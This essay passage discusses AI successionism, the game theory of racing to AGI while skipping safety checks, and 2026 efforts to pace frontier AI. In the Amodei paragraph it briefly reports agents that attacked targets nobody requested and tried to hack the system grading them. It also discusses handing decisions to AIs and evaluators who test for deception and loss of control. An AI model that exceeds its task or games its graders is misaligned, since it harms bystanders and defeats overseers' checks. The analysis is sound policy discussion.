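A milder proposal leaves people alive but gives the important decisions to AIs that think about morality more carefully than we do. The best argument for it is historical. Whole societies have approved of slavery, and we are presumably making a comparable mistake now, so a better moral reasoner might spare the victims of that mistake. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that a resigned version of this idea has become common in San Francisco. An AI developer at a large lab told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no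 other option and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such optimistic futures leave little room for human self-determination.

People could get much of the benefit by asking these AIs for advice and keeping the right to refuse it. Giving the AIs authority makes a difference only when people would have rejected the advice. Sometimes they would be rejecting wisdom, as slaveholders did, but if an AI had gone wrong, refusing would be their only protection.

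### Whether the idea spreads because it comforts people

Kulveit tries to explain attitudes like the lab employee's resignation. He asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or have grown up believing that technology makes life better. These conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, and as people repeat and recombine ideas, the ones that relieve the discomfort tend to catch on. Successionism relieves it very well, because it casts the builder as a hero on the right side of history and promises that the future will be good. Kulveit says it is less common than some other remedies, such as the belief that it's better for "the good guys" to build AGI first.

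He also lists the older ideas that people combine into the new one, including contempt for humanity, extending moral concern to new groups, and the thought that AIs are our children. Two of his examples are remarks by Faggella, who calls "dumb apes forever" a bad ending for life on Earth and imagines a being as far above humans as humans are above rodents.

The theory only partly fits Faggella. He doesn't build AGI, so he has no work to excuse, and he wants the people who do build it to slow down. His company says he had already decided in 2012 that intelligence would develop beyond humanity, long before most people felt any pressure to make peace with the idea. But he expects humanity to fade out whatever happens, which gives him a strong reason to want the ending to be a good one.

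Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that he is wrong. A man who drives over a bridge every day has a strong motive to believe it's safe, but only an inspection can show whether it is. His motive does make his confidence less useful to other people. Likewise, if AI engineers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them believe it is hardly evidence for it, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

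One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has some of the same concerns about the spread of ideas of doom. He calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous" but leaves his direct arguments against them to an appendix. Faggella also psychologizes his opponents, both the executives who avoid the subject and the people who hope to merge with AI.

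Samuel thinks successionism meets a spiritual need. On a Vox podcast, she discussed its debt to religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. In her article, she argues that people who find it repulsive must offer a positive vision. She wants a new humanism because she finds the most common version inadequate. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, for example, urges people "to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Samuel doubts this is enough guidance, since humans have always changed. Farming reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to.

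So Panickssery's humanism would have to include a way to decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse. She suggests part of an answer when she considers editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant. She is unsure, but thinks she might agree to this if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. Under that rule, the cancer researcher at B2 could have her memory implant. The rule is less helpful when one person endorses a change that everyone around her would have to live with.

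## The race to AGI: speed, power and control

A company that builds AGI imposes a change on everyone else, whether or not they endorse it. The later chapters of the Future of Life Institute episode discuss the forces behind such a change. Faggella discussed many of the same topics with Koetsier that spring. He opposed a race, even though he wants machines to succeed humanity eventually.

### Why a believer in succession opposes a race

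Faggella thinks building a worthy successor takes deliberate work, but a race rewards whoever finishes first. Consciousness and open-ended self-creation don't obviously help a developer finish sooner, and looking for them takes time.

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, are equally close to AGI. Each can spend a year checking whether its system is worthy and fixing it if it isn't, or it can skip the checks. Say that a checked system has a 60% chance of being worthy and an unchecked one has a 10% chance. If both developers make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one skips the checks, it finishes first 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they give the following results:

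| | Beta checks | Beta skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alpha checks** | Alpha wins 50% of the time; the winner is worthy 60% of the time | Alpha wins 10%; worthy 15% |
| **Alpha skips** | Alpha wins 90%; worthy 15% | Alpha wins 50%; worthy 10% |

Skipping the checks raises Alpha's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, whatever Beta does. The same is true for Beta, so both skip them. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, as it would if both had checked, but the chance of a worthy successor drops from 60% to 10%.

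Two conscientious developers could still race if each suspects the other of skipping checks. Suppose both value winning at 100 points and a worthy successor, whoever builds it, at 200. If both check, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 170 points. If only Alpha skips, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.15 × 200 = 120, so it would rather check as long as Beta does. But if Beta skips, Alpha can expect 40 points by checking and 70 by skipping. Both would therefore be better off if they could inspect each other's work.

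In the earlier calculation about waiting for a reliable test, a single decision-maker controlled the handover. In a race, a developer that waits alone mostly leaves the decision to its rival. This is why Faggella, who wants delay, calls for coordination between companies and states and not just for patience.

### Waiting, pausing and the case against regulation

Faggella devoted most of the first series of The Trajectory to this problem. Yoshua Bengio's episode, "Why We Shouldn't Blast Off to AGI Just Yet", came out in March 2024. Faggella told Koetsier that Bengio had argued that nobody can assume the first product of an arms race will bring a great flourishing of value, and that people should have sympathy for the humans and other life alive today. Faggella makes the first argument himself. The second is a reason to go slowly even towards a worthy successor, since a sudden handover could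 be terrible for those who live through it.

In his episode the following month, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, argued for a pause. He and Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An advantage of a pause is that outsiders only have to judge whether Alpha is training a large model, not whether its checks were good enough. But when the pause ends, both developers face the same payoffs as before, unless somebody has used the time to change them.

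A week before Docker's episode, Faggella released an interview titled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good" with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the lead organiser of the Panama City conference. Many people in the open row of Faggella's grid go further and see regulation as a way for governments to take control. They argue that small companies often can't afford the licences and audits that large ones can, so strict rules would leave AGI with a few companies and the officials who supervise them. AGI might then make that group very hard to remove.

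Faggella accepts part of this, since he calls authoritarianism the risk of tight control. The argument is stronger against rules that apply to everyone than against rules that apply only to the few developers near the frontier. It also leaves out how much power an unregulated race could concentrate. If the first AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, the race ends with one winner, which in the table is usually the developer that skipped the checks.

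Open-source AI is supposed to prevent this by giving everyone the same tools. Publishing a model also lets outside researchers look for faults that its developer missed. But an agreement between Alpha and Beta is worth much less if thousands of other people can download a nearly finished AGI and complete it, and nobody can recall a published model. Faggella prefers coordination, which rules out publishing everything, though he dislikes how people call each other stupid over open source. Bengio's compromise, to favor openness in general but not for the most powerful systems, makes sense if people can tell in advance which systems those are.

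### What Faggella saw in business

Faggella knew far more about ordinary companies than about the laboratories racing to build AGI. He told Koetsier that even if all hardware and software development stopped that day, "we haven't seen even 2%" of what existing AI could do. His example was an insurance industry rebuilt with 2024 technology. He offered no measurement to support his rough figure of 2%, but his explanation is plausible. Banks, insurers and drug companies may be 150 years old, and their habits and computer systems are slow to change. He expected gigantic changes as new competitors appeared. A new insurer has no old departments to reorganise, so AI could move power from established companies to newcomers even if nobody ever built AGI.

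If he was even roughly right, the figure is also a good argument for delay. It would mean that companies have barely begun to use the AI they already have, so a few years without stronger models would still bring a great deal of economic progress. This weakens the usual objection that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits. People would still lose the benefits that need much better AI, such as some new medicines.

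He expected private life to change just as much without further breakthroughs. Algorithms already choose much of what people see on YouTube or Twitter. He thought AI would soon generate the entire experience to suit each viewer, perhaps with better virtual-reality headsets. He said he would like his window in Boston to show a purple sky with a dragon in it. Koetsier was more worried about elections and what he called "the destruction of truth". If both are right, people may have to decide whether to hand the future over to AI while AI systems choose or invent most of what people see and hear about it.

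Few of the executives Faggella met were thinking that far ahead. ChatGPT had made some impression, he said, but most people would need a bigger shock to take posthuman questions seriously. He gave a different reason for the AI labs' silence. In 2025 he said that people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it" (Tangermann, *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*). He presumably had investors, customers and regulators in mind.

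This goes too far as a claim about extinction, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It is more convincing as a claim about succession. A company can say that its product would be dangerous in careless hands and still sell it, but it can hardly tell customers that the product will replace them if everything goes well. Faggella described his own San Francisco gathering as, if anything, an "advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress".

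### How the race looks in late 2026

At the end of their interview, Koetsier looked forward to seeing how things developed over the next 5 to 30 years. Faggella answered, "We may only have two or three," and three years would end in spring 2027.

He was right to expect rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons measured for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

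A separate METR report suggests that AI is already speeding up the race. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the two-developer example, RSI would make a small lead much more valuable, so the developers would be more tempted to skip the checks.

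Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such measurements exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap fits Faggella's observation that real organisations are messy places for AI to work in, and it appears even inside the companies that build the models. But Naam's figures don't rule out the acceleration that METR found, because a laboratory can still move twice as fast if AI handles thousands of short tasks.

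Faggella described a reckless race as one in which somebody runs the first thing resembling AGI on a vast number of chips. Computing power still matters a great deal, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. Reliance on better algorithms makes a race harder to police, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect algorithmic improvements.

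OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would give Alpha and Beta a shared number to watch. But the number doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its models more capable without passing the limit. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but says a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

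The silence Faggella complained of has partly ended. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cites the speed-up from AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

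Amodei still believes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares using them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for laboratory research, but it is much weaker against Faggella's reason for delay. Governments could have used the time to negotiate treaties and set up inspections, which don't require advanced models, and had some of these in place when the models became dangerous.

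By November Amodei was proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

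Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. If enough good researchers chose employers this way, a developer that skipped its checks would lose staff and some of its 40-point advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that this racing pushes its rivals to race as well.

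In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) suspects that rules designed by the leading company will favor it. He doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic could stay independent, since those who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for the same jobs. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He shares the open camp's worry about concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion, that the state should regulate more. Karpf was writing in September about a largely voluntary plan, and Amodei's November proposal for binding law addresses part of his criticism.

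These measures would bring about much of the coordination that Faggella wanted, but they wouldn't test whether an AI is worthy of replacing people, which is what he cares about most. Evaluators look for deception, dangerous abilities and signs that a company is losing control of its models. A machine that felt nothing could pass all of those tests, and a 27-hour time horizon isn't evidence of whether it would be good for that machine to inherit the future. Amodei wants time to make AI safe for people, and Faggella also wants time to make it a worthy successor, but they could support many of the same laws in the meantime.

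Such laws would still not cover China, and two rival states face the same temptation as Alpha and Beta. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises. Each government can use it to learn about the other's accidents, but not to inspect the other's laboratories.
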